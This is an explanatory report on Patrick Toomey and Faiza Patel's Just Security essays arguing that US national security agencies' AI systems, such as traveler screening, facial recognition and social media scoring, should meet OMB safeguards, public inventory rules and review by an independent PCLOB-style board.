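# Patrick Toomey's Just Security writing on oversight of national security AI

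## The essays and the exemption they oppose

US intelligence, defense and homeland security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze intercepted messages, screen travelers, recognize faces and steer weapons. The government's general rules for its own AI exempt much of this use. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that these agencies should follow the same basic safeguards as the rest of the government. He has made this argument in Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy.

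Toomey is deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, where he leads the work on AI. He has also litigated against surveillance programs and represented Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly investigated, according to his Just Security author page.

Toomey's argument predates the essays. In March 2021 he announced an ACLU request for records on intelligence agencies' AI tools. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress, had just urged those agencies to build AI into every stage of intelligence work by 2025. Toomey objected that the commission put deployment ahead of safeguards.

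Just Security published four pieces by him between December 2023 and October 2024. He wrote three of them with Faiza Patel, who directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University:

- *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, with Patel, December 21, 2023
- *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, with Patel, April 4, 2024
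- *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, with Patel, April 26, 2024
- a solo comment in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a roundup of expert reactions, October 25, 2024

### Two sets of rules

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. In it, he told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies run, to write rules for federal use of AI. In section 4.8, he asked for a separate memorandum on "national security systems". Two days after Biden signed the order, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, circulated a draft of the general rules, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023). OMB issued the final version under the same title on March 28, 2024 (OMB, 2024).

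This OMB guidance set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test a system under real-world conditions, monitor it in use, train the staff who ran it and reduce the risks they found. An office that had not helped build the system had to review it, but that office could be in the same agency. For AI that affected people's rights, agencies also had to check for discrimination, consult the groups affected, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a way to contest it. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

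The first of these practices is the impact assessment, a written study that an agency had to complete before using a system and keep up to date afterwards. Under the guidance, the assessment had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, with metrics where possible. It also had to identify the people the system would affect most, describe how the system could fail and what the agency would do about those risks, and cover the data's source, quality and suitability for the task. The agency was not to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

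None of this applied to AI that was part of a national security system. Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines the term mostly by function. It covers any information system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence activities, national security cryptology, or command and control of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine administrative ones such as payroll, and systems that hold information classified for reasons of defense or foreign policy.

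Other exclusions overlapped with this one. Patel explained in *Statement of Faiza Patel* (2023) that the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 left out the intelligence agencies altogether and excused the Defense Department from keeping an inventory of the AI systems it uses. Agencies could also withhold sensitive law enforcement information from their public inventories. A program could therefore escape scrutiny because of the agency that ran it, the work it did or the information it held. Parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) belong to the intelligence community, so the exclusions reached well into domestic work.

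President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the guidance as defunct in its entry *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB issued a replacement on April 3, 2025. AGORA's entry for it, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), describes a memorandum that puts innovation first but still requires risk management for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum keeps impact assessments and the exemption for AI used as a component of a national security system. Those systems fall under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which rolls back Biden-era oversight requirements, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

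The legal category of national security system does not itself imply looser rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM-12*, also from 2026, holds national security systems to cybersecurity requirements that equal or exceed those for other federal systems. The comparison with AI is limited because cybersecurity rules protect an agency's own secrets, which gives the agency a strong reason to want them, while AI safeguards mostly protect people outside the agency. If anything, that difference in incentives is a reason to put the AI safeguards in writing.

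### The argument of December 2023

Patel and Toomey begin with AI's direct effects on people in the United States. In the December essay, they cite facial recognition, social media monitoring and the algorithmic scoring of travelers. A wrong result can lead to a search, a missed flight or an investigation, regardless of the system's legal label.

They then argue that the OMB practices are modest requirements for such tools. An agency should know whether a system works, have it independently tested, and reduce the harm it does. The strongest support for this step is in *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023), Toomey's written testimony to a Senate forum on December 6, 2023. He noted that the draft guidance already treated facial matching, immigration and asylum decisions, and risk assessments of people entering the country as uses that affect rights. So the administration had accepted that these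 uses call for safeguards, but it exempted the agencies that rely on those uses most.

The remaining premise is secrecy. According to the December essay, the public can barely gauge what these agencies do with AI. The essay of April 26, 2024 explains why that matters. People rarely learn that a national security system played a part in a decision about them, so they have little basis for a lawsuit, and those who do sue face classified evidence. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box* (2024), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, independently reached a similar view, that opaque algorithms inside secret programs make existing oversight problems worse. Complaints, lawsuits and press reports can expose failures in a civilian agency's software. National security agencies face fewer of these outside checks, so they have to rely more on internal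 testing.

This premise holds only in a moderate form, because secrecy weakens outside checks but does not remove them. Congressional committees and inspectors general can examine secret programs, and the December essay relies on an inspector general's audit.

Patel and Toomey conclude from these premises that the same baseline should apply across the government, with exceptions that are narrow, public and strictly justified by a specific security need. They also ask Congress for an independent oversight body.

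### What the evidence supports

The essay's leading example is the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to select travelers for closer inspection. Toomey told the senators that it combines secret rules with biographic and other data to judge whether a person poses a threat. Its judgments can lead to long detentions at the border, intrusive searches or unexplained visa denials. DHS also uses the system to vet applicants for immigration benefits, look for fraud and pursue cases to strip people of citizenship. Toomey cites DHS's own privacy assessments from 2017 and 2020 for these uses, so the basic description is well supported.

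Toomey has less evidence for his claim of bias. The system draws on terrorism watchlists, some of which consist disproportionately of Muslims, and he infers that its output may repeat the pattern. He has no error rates to cite, and his complaint is that DHS has published none. An impact assessment would have to address whether the output is biased.

It is less clear whether the exemption is the obstacle. Neither author shows that DHS classes the Automated Targeting System as a national security system, and their April 4 essay concedes that the limits of the category are unclear in practice. The December essay also does not discuss that OMB excluded from its definition of AI any system whose behavior follows only from rules that humans wrote. If the secret rule sets fit that description, the guidance would not have applied to them even without an exemption for national security.

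The second example is a $3.4 million DHS contract with researchers to develop algorithms that would score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies, for use by immigration authorities. The figure comes from the December essay. In his testimony, Toomey cites a June 2023 Vice report on a DHS project called Night Fury, which was to give social media users "risk scores". The contract is good evidence of what DHS wanted, but little evidence of how any finished product performed.

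Patel and Toomey also report that in 2017 the DHS inspector general faulted five pilot programs for social media monitoring because the department had not measured whether they worked. That finding fits their argument closely because an impact assessment requires measuring effectiveness. It does not show that the pilots failed, and the audit is too old to be much evidence of how accurate current tools are. Patel's testimony to the forum provides better evidence of failure. She quotes a 2016 DHS brief on refugee vetting, which found that social media produced no "clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had flagged. She adds that intelligence officials later judged that using social media handles in visa screening had "no value".

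According to the essay, police use of facial recognition had led to six reported cases of Black people being wrongly arrested and jailed. These are serious, concrete harms, but they come from ordinary policing. The OMB guidance would not have prevented an arrest by local officers, because it bound only federal agencies. Toomey makes the inference explicit in his testimony, where he places the arrests in "the law enforcement context" and argues that national security uses are likely to produce similar errors.

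Patel's testimony on the FBI closes part of the gap. She draws on reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2016 GAO found that the FBI had tested how often its facial recognition system found a person who was in the database, but only under one scenario, and had not tested how often it matched the wrong person. The bureau reasoned that the software merely generates leads, up to 50 candidates per search, and so cannot produce a false positive. GAO answered that leaving out wrong matches gave an incomplete picture of accuracy. It reported in 2021 that the FBI did not track which outside facial recognition systems its employees used, and in 2023 that almost none of the agents using Clearview AI, a commercial service built on photos scraped from the internet, had received training in it.

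The GAO reports are probably stronger evidence for the argument about baseline rules than the six arrests. They concern the FBI, a federal agency with intelligence functions, and document that it lacked testing and training that the OMB practices would have required. We don't know how many people these omissions have harmed. The authors can fairly blame secrecy for some of that ignorance, but it also makes their claim about the scale of the harm hard to check.

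### Speed and separate rules

Patel and Toomey were in the minority at the Senate forum, a closed session that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three colleagues. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists two civil society groups and one labor union among the 21 participants, most of whom came from the technology and defense industries. Patel and Toomey write that the vast majority of the executives and former officials there wanted national security agencies to adopt AI quickly.

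The case for speed rests on competition with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warned in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security* that the American military could lose its technological edge within a decade unless it adopted AI faster. Rozanski (2023), who runs the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, made the same case on its behalf in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, writing that rivalry between great powers "demands speed". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, argued in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* that the main obstacle was the Defense Department's own policies and processes rather than the technology. On this view, another layer of mandatory paperwork puts the military at a disadvantage.

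Brandon Tseng, president of Shield AI, which builds autonomous pilots for military aircraft, went further and defended the exemption. *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023) called it "a wise step" and asked Congress for similar waivers. Tseng argued that the law should distinguish consumer uses of AI from systems built for war, and that the Defense Department already had more guidance on AI than any other agency, including a directive requiring weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Aerospace Industries Association (2023) had also welcomed the plan for a separate national security memorandum. In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), its president, Eric Fanning, said he wanted purchasing agencies and their suppliers to keep working out the rules together.

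Support for speed was broader than support for separate rules. Schmidt, Rozanski and Allen did not ask for an exemption in their statements. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), Schumer listed American leadership, more investment and competition with China as points of consensus. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led two Pentagon AI organizations, pressed for faster adoption and more tolerance of risk, but in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023) he saw "no inherent contradiction" between moving fast and testing properly. Rozanski expected testing to become the biggest bottleneck in buying AI systems, so he asked Congress to give the testers guidance and money.

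The essays argue that exceptions can be made for particular uses. Toomey proposed equivalent protections wherever possible, adjusted only for specific uses where security strictly requires it and someone oversees the exception. This answers Tseng better than it may seem to, because Tseng was talking about F-16s and drones, while Toomey was talking about border searches and watchlists. The legal category can include both, so a blanket exemption gives a traveler-screening program the latitude Tseng wanted for an aircraft in combat. Fanning's suggestion that controls should rise with the level of potential harm is closer to Toomey's approach than to an exemption by agency.

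Toomey could also cite the commission that Schmidt had led, which recommended that security agencies assess the risks of their AI to free expression, equal protection and privacy. Toomey said the government had ignored this advice. He also disputed that existing guidance filled the gap, because the Defense Department's toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary and the intelligence agencies' ethics principles were six general statements. Tseng could cite a binding directive on weapons, but the opposing statements contained nothing comparable on surveillance and vetting.

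The draft OMB guidance already let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This helps Patel and Toomey's case, since an agency with an urgent mission could have sought a waiver for one system and didn't need an exemption for all of them. But Patel called the waiver a significant loophole, with a standard too easy to meet and no public reporting. The ACLU credited the final version with more openness about waivers. A strict and public exception is harder to arrange for a classified program, because describing the exception could reveal the program. In the December essay, Patel and Toomey give no worked example of such an exception and don't say who would approve it.

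## Public reporting on secret AI systems

In their second Just Security essay, published on April 4, 2024, Patel and Toomey discussed what agencies could tell the public about secret AI systems. They asked the White House, which was then drafting the 2024 memorandum, to start from the transparency rules in the OMB guidance and adjust them only to protect classified information.

### What agencies would have to disclose

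Patel and Toomey begin by proposing that the White House publish criteria and examples for what counts as a national security system, especially at the FBI and DHS, whose work mixes law enforcement, immigration and border security. Otherwise an agency could use the label to avoid the general rules.

Each agency would then submit an AI inventory, a list of the systems it believes fit the definition. An entry would contain:

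- how the system relies on AI or other automation
- its intended purpose and any later modifications
- its actual uses, by the agency and by others, including any in law enforcement or immigration
- how staff interact with it
- a summary of its training data
- the categories of data that go in and come out
- its privacy protections
- the risks it creates for civil rights and civil liberties

Listing both intended and actual uses would show when an agency had used a foreign intelligence tool on immigrants. The agency would also have to document why the system qualifies as a national security system. OMB would check that reasoning for unclassified systems, the Defense Department for classified military systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, for classified intelligence systems. Any system that failed the check would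 be subject to the OMB guidance.

The choice of reviewers is the weak point, because the Defense Department would judge labels its own components had chosen, and ODNI would judge the agencies it leads. These reviewers would probably catch careless labels more often than self-serving ones.

For unclassified systems, agencies would have to publish their inventories, impact assessments, studies of effectiveness, governing policies and legal memoranda. For classified systems, they would have to put the same documents through declassification review to decide which parts the public can see. If redactions would make a document unintelligible, the agency would write an unclassified summary. Patel and Toomey acknowledge that some of this goes beyond the OMB guidance. But for classified systems, agencies would mainly be required to review documents, and an agency could review every one and release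 very little.

They also want better privacy impact assessments, the documents in which agencies explain how a system handles personal information and what risks it poses. Agencies often publish these years after a system goes into use, or skip them for new capabilities on the theory that an older assessment covers them. The essay's best example is the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System, which uses AI to process and score tips from calls, electronic leads and social media posts. Its privacy assessment did not mention AI.

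An audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had published an AI policy, set up an ethics council and taken an inventory of its AI uses. The FBI's uses of AI doubled in 2025, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the same article that the department's public inventory made it "extremely difficult" to tell how good the tools are or who audits them.

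A more recent example of a skipped assessment involves Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, which began using a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app by that November, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), although DHS had concluded in a preliminary analysis that the app required one.

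The last part of the proposal is an annual report from each agency on its national security AI. The report would cover the decisions staff made with each system, the system's data, its error rates and thresholds (for example, the score at which it flags someone), and who has access to it. For systems that affect the rights or safety of people in the United States, the agency would also include statistics on the nature and scale of those effects.

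Error rates are harder to report than the essay suggests, because measuring them requires knowing the right answers. Those are usually available for face matching but often not for predictions that a traveler might be dangerous, since the government may never find out whether the prediction was right. Agencies can also define "error" so that their mistakes don't count, as the FBI did with its facial recognition leads. The reports would need a common definition of error, which Patel and Toomey don't supply.

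### The surveillance precedent

Their main evidence that such reporting can work comes from surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed how broad its surveillance was. Intelligence officials then acknowledged that withholding basic facts had damaged public trust and promised to disclose more.

Two practices from the following decade serve as models. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must review significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some surveillance in secret, and release as much of them as practicable. The published versions typically describe the program, its violations of the rules and the court's legal reasoning, with some operational details blacked out. The government also publishes yearly statistics on surveillance orders and how many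 people certain programs affected.

Both practices continue. ODNI's 13th annual transparency report, released in 2026, shows a rise in the number of targets under Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The government also published a March 18, 2025, court order renewing the program, though it took almost six months to do so. Inspectors general also disclose some information. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* draws on a formerly secret report by an internal watchdog.

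Disclosure has been less straightforward than the essay implies. The ACLU had to sue for surveillance court opinions that the government was already legally required to release as far as practicable, though that requirement gave the ACLU something specific to demand. It filed the case in February 2023, and the court closed it in April 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Civil Liberties Union v. National Security Agency*. The ACLU's list of case documents includes a July 2023 surveillance court opinion on Section 702.

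Surveillance reporting practices may not carry over easily to AI. A surveillance court opinion exists because a judge outside the agency had to understand a program to rule on it. An algorithm may never come before a judge, and if no one writes an impact assessment, there may be nothing worth declassifying. The statistics are also hard to adapt. Agencies can count court orders and targets because the law defines them, but a model might score millions of people without an order naming any of them, and someone would have to decide which of those people the system had "affected".

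The larger difficulty is that disclosure can help targets evade detection. Knowing the legal limits of a surveillance program gives a target only modest help in avoiding it, but someone who knows which data a model weighs and what score triggers an alert can try to stay under that score or feed the model misleading data. This is a good reason to withhold thresholds and detailed lists of inputs, but not a system's purpose, the rules for using it or whether a person checks its output.

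Patel and Toomey partly allow for this by asking for categories of inputs rather than individual variables, and by accepting that agencies may have to keep operational details of defense and foreign intelligence systems secret. But they also put thresholds in the annual reports without discussing evasion. Error rates deserve a similar distinction. An adversary could use the share of real threats that a system misses to estimate the odds of getting past it, while the share of harmless people it flags is mostly useful to the public for judging the harm it does. An agency could often publish the second figure and keep the first secret.

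### A hypothetical targeting tool

The NSA could plausibly have a model that searches intercepted communications and suggests new people for its analysts to target. *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (Rather, 2024), a records request on behalf of the ACLU, raised the possibility that the agency uses AI to select surveillance targets. The NSA's inspector general had already discussed the agency's "Rules-Based Targeting" tools in an unclassified report, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022), although tools that only follow written rules may not count as AI.

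Patel and Toomey do not say which fields the NSA should publish for a tool like this, so the sorting below is this report's own.

| Inventory field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Publish | The NSA already acknowledges using AI in signals intelligence |
| Later modifications | Withhold | A change can show what the tool had been missing |
| Reliance on AI | Summarize | "It ranks people for review" is safe to say, but the model's design is not |
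| Actual uses | Publish | The public needs to know if police or immigration officers receive the results |
| Staff interaction | Publish | This shows whether an analyst must approve each suggestion |
| Training data | Summarize | The NSA could say whether Americans' messages are included without naming its sources |
| Input categories | Summarize | A precise list would tell targets what to avoid |
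| Output categories | Publish | A list of suggested targets is what anyone would expect |
| Privacy protections | Publish | Released court opinions already describe similar rules |
| Risks to rights | Publish | The NSA could remove examples from real operations |
| Reason for the national security label | Publish | Intelligence use meets the legal definition by itself |

The first row is based on public remarks by General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director. He said the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission", according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023).

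Seven of the eleven fields could probably be made public, and only one would have to stay entirely secret. The judgment about actual uses is the least certain, because naming an agency that receives the results might expose a classified partnership. What could be published also depends on the tool. If the NSA had built a model to find a few foreign spies inside one company, even its purpose might have to stay secret. For a broad tool that could sweep in many Americans, refusing to publish anything is much harder to defend.

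### The ACLU's requests for records

Without an inventory, outsiders have to request documents one at a time. In March 2021, the ACLU sent a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request to the CIA, the NSA, DHS and other agencies, Axios' *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI* reported. Toomey said then that he was especially concerned about vetting and screening at DHS and about tools that analyze voice, data and video. It is unclear what, if anything, the agencies released in response.

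The next attempt, on March 7, 2024, was narrower. Shaiba Rather, a fellow at the ACLU, wrote to the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's inspector general, naming particular documents. These included the NSA's "roadmap" for AI, which Nakasone had said was complete, and a 2022 evaluation of the agency's AI by two inspectors general. The NSA Office of the Inspector General had already mentioned that evaluation in an unclassified report to Congress.

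Seven weeks later the ACLU had received none of the records. On April 25, 2024, it sued the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department in federal court in New York (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024). The ACLU pointed out that the NSA had talked publicly about its AI and promised openness while withholding the documents, according to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. In its case summary, the ACLU (2024) noted that the NSA uses AI to gather information on foreign governments, process human language, look for cyber threats and monitor its own analysts. It warned that a bad tip from a flawed algorithm could reach DHS or the FBI and lead to someone being watchlisted or wrongfully arrested, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

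The summary, last updated in May 2024, lists the suit as ongoing and shows no released records. The Defense Department's inspector general now offers a copy of the *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in its FOIA reading room. The report's page there still describes it as classified, so the public copy is presumably redacted. The page gives no release date and does not mention the lawsuit, which may or may not have prompted the release. This document is the clearest result so far, though a modest one for requests that began in 2021.

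### What the DHS inventory reveals

DHS already publishes an AI inventory. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* notes that the 2024 edition leaves out classified tools, so the inventory shows how much an agency discloses when it has relatively little reason for secrecy.

DHS's 2023 AI inventory listed 67 uses. The next one covered 158 active uses and added some technical metrics, which Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called a significant achievement. The January 2026 inventory has 238 entries, some for systems not yet in use. More than half came from ICE and Customs and Border Protection, and ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

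DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* says that the Mobile Fortify app confirms people's identities in the field, and lists speed and efficiency as the expected benefits. It labels the app "high-impact", the category that triggers OMB's safeguards. ICE discloses that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. ICE answers a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gives no results or error rate, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out.

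ICE's admission that it doesn't test the models is useful, and the public might not have learned this otherwise. But someone the app misidentified would still not learn how often that happens.

How DHS labels its AI uses matters as much as how it describes them. DHS deemed 55 uses high-impact and excused another 49 that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. One of the 49 is ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE find people. DHS argues that the tool's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision because officers review the leads. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy. She has a point, because the software shapes the decision when officers see only the addresses it found. Human review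 can still catch mistakes, but to show that it does, DHS would need to report how often officers reject leads.

In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. They argue that the public cannot assess the risks and effects of particular systems from the inventory. GAO, by contrast, found in February 2026 that the inventory contained the required information. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because GAO did not assess the systems' accuracy or effects, and an inventory can contain all the required information but still reveal little about the systems it lists.

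The list may also be incomplete or incorrect. According to EconoTimes, the DHS inspector general found that the department had left out of its public reporting 66 uses that appeared in its internal inventory, without a formal justification. In an earlier audit, GAO checked two cybersecurity entries and found that one was not AI. FedScoop reports that DHS revised the inventory in mid-2026, months after OMB's April 3 deadline, and that some of the changes raised new questions. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October of that year, DHS gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the bans on certain uses.

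These failures are a reason to strengthen Patel and Toomey's proposal rather than drop it. The annual reports are probably the more valuable half of the plan, because they would have required an error rate for Mobile Fortify and the inventory fields would not. The DHS experience also suggests that someone other than the agency has to check the entries. Journalists and advocates could challenge the label on ELITE because DHS had published it, but only an official with a security clearance could challenge the entry for a classified system.

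## An independent board to review national security AI

In an April 26, 2024, essay in Just Security, Patel and Toomey asked Congress for an independent body with access to classified information to review national security AI. They called it an AI oversight authority. Congress could expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-seat federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, or create a new body modeled on it.

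### PCLOB as a model

PCLOB has existed in its current form since 2007. It belongs to the executive branch but not to any of the agencies it reviews. Its members weigh the need for a counterterrorism program against the harm to privacy and civil liberties. They can read classified documents and question officials, and if they are refused, they can raise the refusal with the head of the agency. They report to Congress and must publish as much of each report as secrecy rules allow, but they cannot order an agency to do anything.

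Patel and Toomey want an outside reviewer because, they argue, agency leaders often sideline their own civil liberties offices, and agency lawyers can interpret safeguards away when nobody outside is watching. Their best evidence that PCLOB does better is its reviews of two NSA programs, the bulk collection of Americans' call records and surveillance under Section 702. The board explained to the public how the programs worked, judged the programs' effectiveness using the agencies' own information, and recommended changes.

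The call records program also shows that nonbinding advice can have an effect. In 2014 the board recommended ending the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. But Snowden's leak had already made the program notorious, so the board deserves only part of the credit. A recommendation about an AI system that nobody has leaked would probably put less pressure on Congress.

Patel and Toomey admit that the board's record is uneven. They mention criticism of its weak report on Executive Order 12333, which governs much of agencies' overseas surveillance. Critics, including one of the board's members, also faulted it for not seeking declassification of its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool.

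Even a well-run PCLOB would miss some of the AI that worries Patel and Toomey, because its remit is counterterrorism. This remit could exclude tools that the government uses against racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, or in counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans. The board's public reports had also paid little attention to how programs affect racial groups and minorities.

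### What the authority could do

Patel and Toomey keep PCLOB's six-year terms and its limit of three members from one party. They would change most of the rest:

| Feature | PCLOB in 2024 | AI oversight authority |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Counterterrorism programs, except covert operations | All AI used in national security systems |
| Interests to protect | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy, civil liberties and civil rights |
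| Members | Full-time chair, four part-time members | All full-time |
| Members' expertise | Privacy and civil liberties | Also computer science, machine learning and investigating AI's effects |
| Technical help | One identified technologist | Technical staff at competitive pay, plus a committee of outside experts |
| Access | Agency documents and officials | Also underlying data, training and testing processes, and models |
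| Secrecy | Must publish what classification rules allow | Must also ask agencies to declassify its reports |

The board's remit would be very broad, matching the scope of the OMB exemption, from weapons to border screening. Patel and Toomey do not say whether covert operations would stay off limits to the board.

The authority would review a system from planning through deployment and later changes, including the decision to deploy it and any impact assessments and audits. Continuing the review after deployment makes sense for AI because earlier test results may no longer hold once an agency retrains a model or uses it on a new group of people. The authority would also advise agencies before they launch a system. These roles are in some tension because members who helped shape a system's safeguards may be reluctant to condemn it later.

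If the authority found that the need for a system did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it could recommend that the agency stop using it. The agency could refuse, so this power is weaker than the stopping rule in the OMB guidance, which was binding. Patel and Toomey also don't require the agency to respond. Congress could easily require a written response by a deadline, which would make the authority's reports harder to ignore.

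The power to recommend depends heavily on publicity. When a finding stays secret, the agency has to defend its choice only to congressional committees and its own superiors. The duty to seek declassification therefore matters, but the agency can refuse the request.

Access to information looks better designed. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell the authority about existing and proposed systems, so the authority wouldn't have to learn about them from the press. It would also receive any AI inventories. It could get information from the companies that build the systems through PCLOB's procedure, in which the attorney general issues a subpoena at the board's request. That procedure is flawed when the customer is the FBI, because the attorney general oversees the FBI.

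### Money and staff

PCLOB had a budget of $12.3 million in 2023 and 25 staff at the end of that year. Since its creation it had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments. That is a slow pace for about 17 years, even allowing for the classified reports this count leaves out. The board finished one classified report, on the CIA, before losing its quorum in 2017, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

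Patel and Toomey blame the pace partly on the part-time structure. The law limited how many days a year most members could work, and most left after about three years. Only one had served a full six-year term.

They compare PCLOB's budget with the DHS inspector general's $214.9 million, which is more than 17 times as much. The comparison is loose because they give no year for the DHS figure and the inspector general examines a much wider range of problems, though in only one department.

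They also compare PCLOB's budget with counterterrorism spending, which was about $175 billion in 2018. By those figures, PCLOB received about seven cents for every $1,000 the government spent on the programs it was supposed to oversee. But the figures are five years apart, and spending is a poor measure of how much review a program needs. For example, an air campaign costs far more than a watchlist but raises fewer of the questions PCLOB exists to answer.

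DHS had announced a 50-person "AI Corps", twice the size of PCLOB's entire staff, to help it adopt AI. Patel and Toomey want the authority to have the same freedom to pay competitive salaries.

They call for a "sizeable budget" but don't name a figure or say how the authority should choose which systems to review. The DHS inventory alone is long enough that it would have to choose. Even with several times PCLOB's staff, the authority could examine only a small share of national security AI in depth.

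### What advocates asked PCLOB to do

PCLOB took up AI itself in the summer of 2024, when it invited comments for a public forum on the technology's role in counterterrorism. In the ACLU and Brennan Center's *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), dated July 1, the two organizations supplied some of the priorities that the April essay lacks. They asked for detailed investigations of five uses:

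- collecting and analyzing private communications, social media and other sensitive data
- screening travelers and immigrants
- facial recognition
- identifying or recommending targets for lethal strikes
- protecting "soft targets" in the United States

They also wanted PCLOB to compile its own inventory of relevant AI and report on how agencies interpret the term "national security system". This would make the checking of labels more independent than the April 4 essay proposed.

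In their comment, the ACLU and Brennan Center acknowledge that the public doesn't know whether their leading example, the Automated Targeting System, uses AI at all. They ask the board to review it anyway, arguing that simpler algorithms can be just as dangerous. EPIC (2024), a privacy advocacy group, likewise urged PCLOB to look beyond systems that replace or replicate human behavior. A broad definition of AI would prevent an agency from avoiding review by calling its software a set of rules, but it would also add to the workload of a board that was already understaffed.

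The comment sets a stricter standard than the essay for when agencies should stop using a system. They should stop if it is insufficiently tested, unreliable or ineffective, or if they cannot effectively mitigate its risks. The essay's test requires reviewers to weigh security benefits against harm to rights, and people can reasonably disagree about the result. It is easier to establish that tests are missing, so that is probably the better place for a small board to start.

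The ACLU and Brennan Center cite the April 26 essay when they write that no other body in the executive branch independently scrutinizes national security AI. That claim goes too far, because two inspectors general evaluated the NSA's use of AI in 2022. A fairer claim is that no other executive body had PCLOB's mix of outside members, access across agencies and a mandate focused on civil liberties. The citation is also not independent support for the essay, since Patel and Toomey work for the two organizations.

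### The dismissals of 2025

Patel and Toomey discussed terms, party balance and funding as ways to make the authority effective. They did not discuss whether a president could fire its members, an omission that turned out nine months later to be the most important one in their design.

On January 21, 2025, the White House told two PCLOB members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and the White House dismissed them, along with the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. All three were Democrats. EPIC (2025) pointed out that this left the board with one part-time member, Beth Williams. With only one member, it lacks the quorum it needs to act as a board.

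The safeguards that the essay proposed carrying over did not prevent this. LeBlanc's six-year term was due to run until January 2028. The limit of three members from one party restricts whom a president can appoint but does not guarantee the other party any seats.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that Franklin did not join them. The law that governs PCLOB does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members, so the court had to decide whether it did so implicitly. Judge Reggie Walton ruled on May 21, 2025, that it did, because Congress had set up the board to be independent. He ordered the government to reinstate both men.

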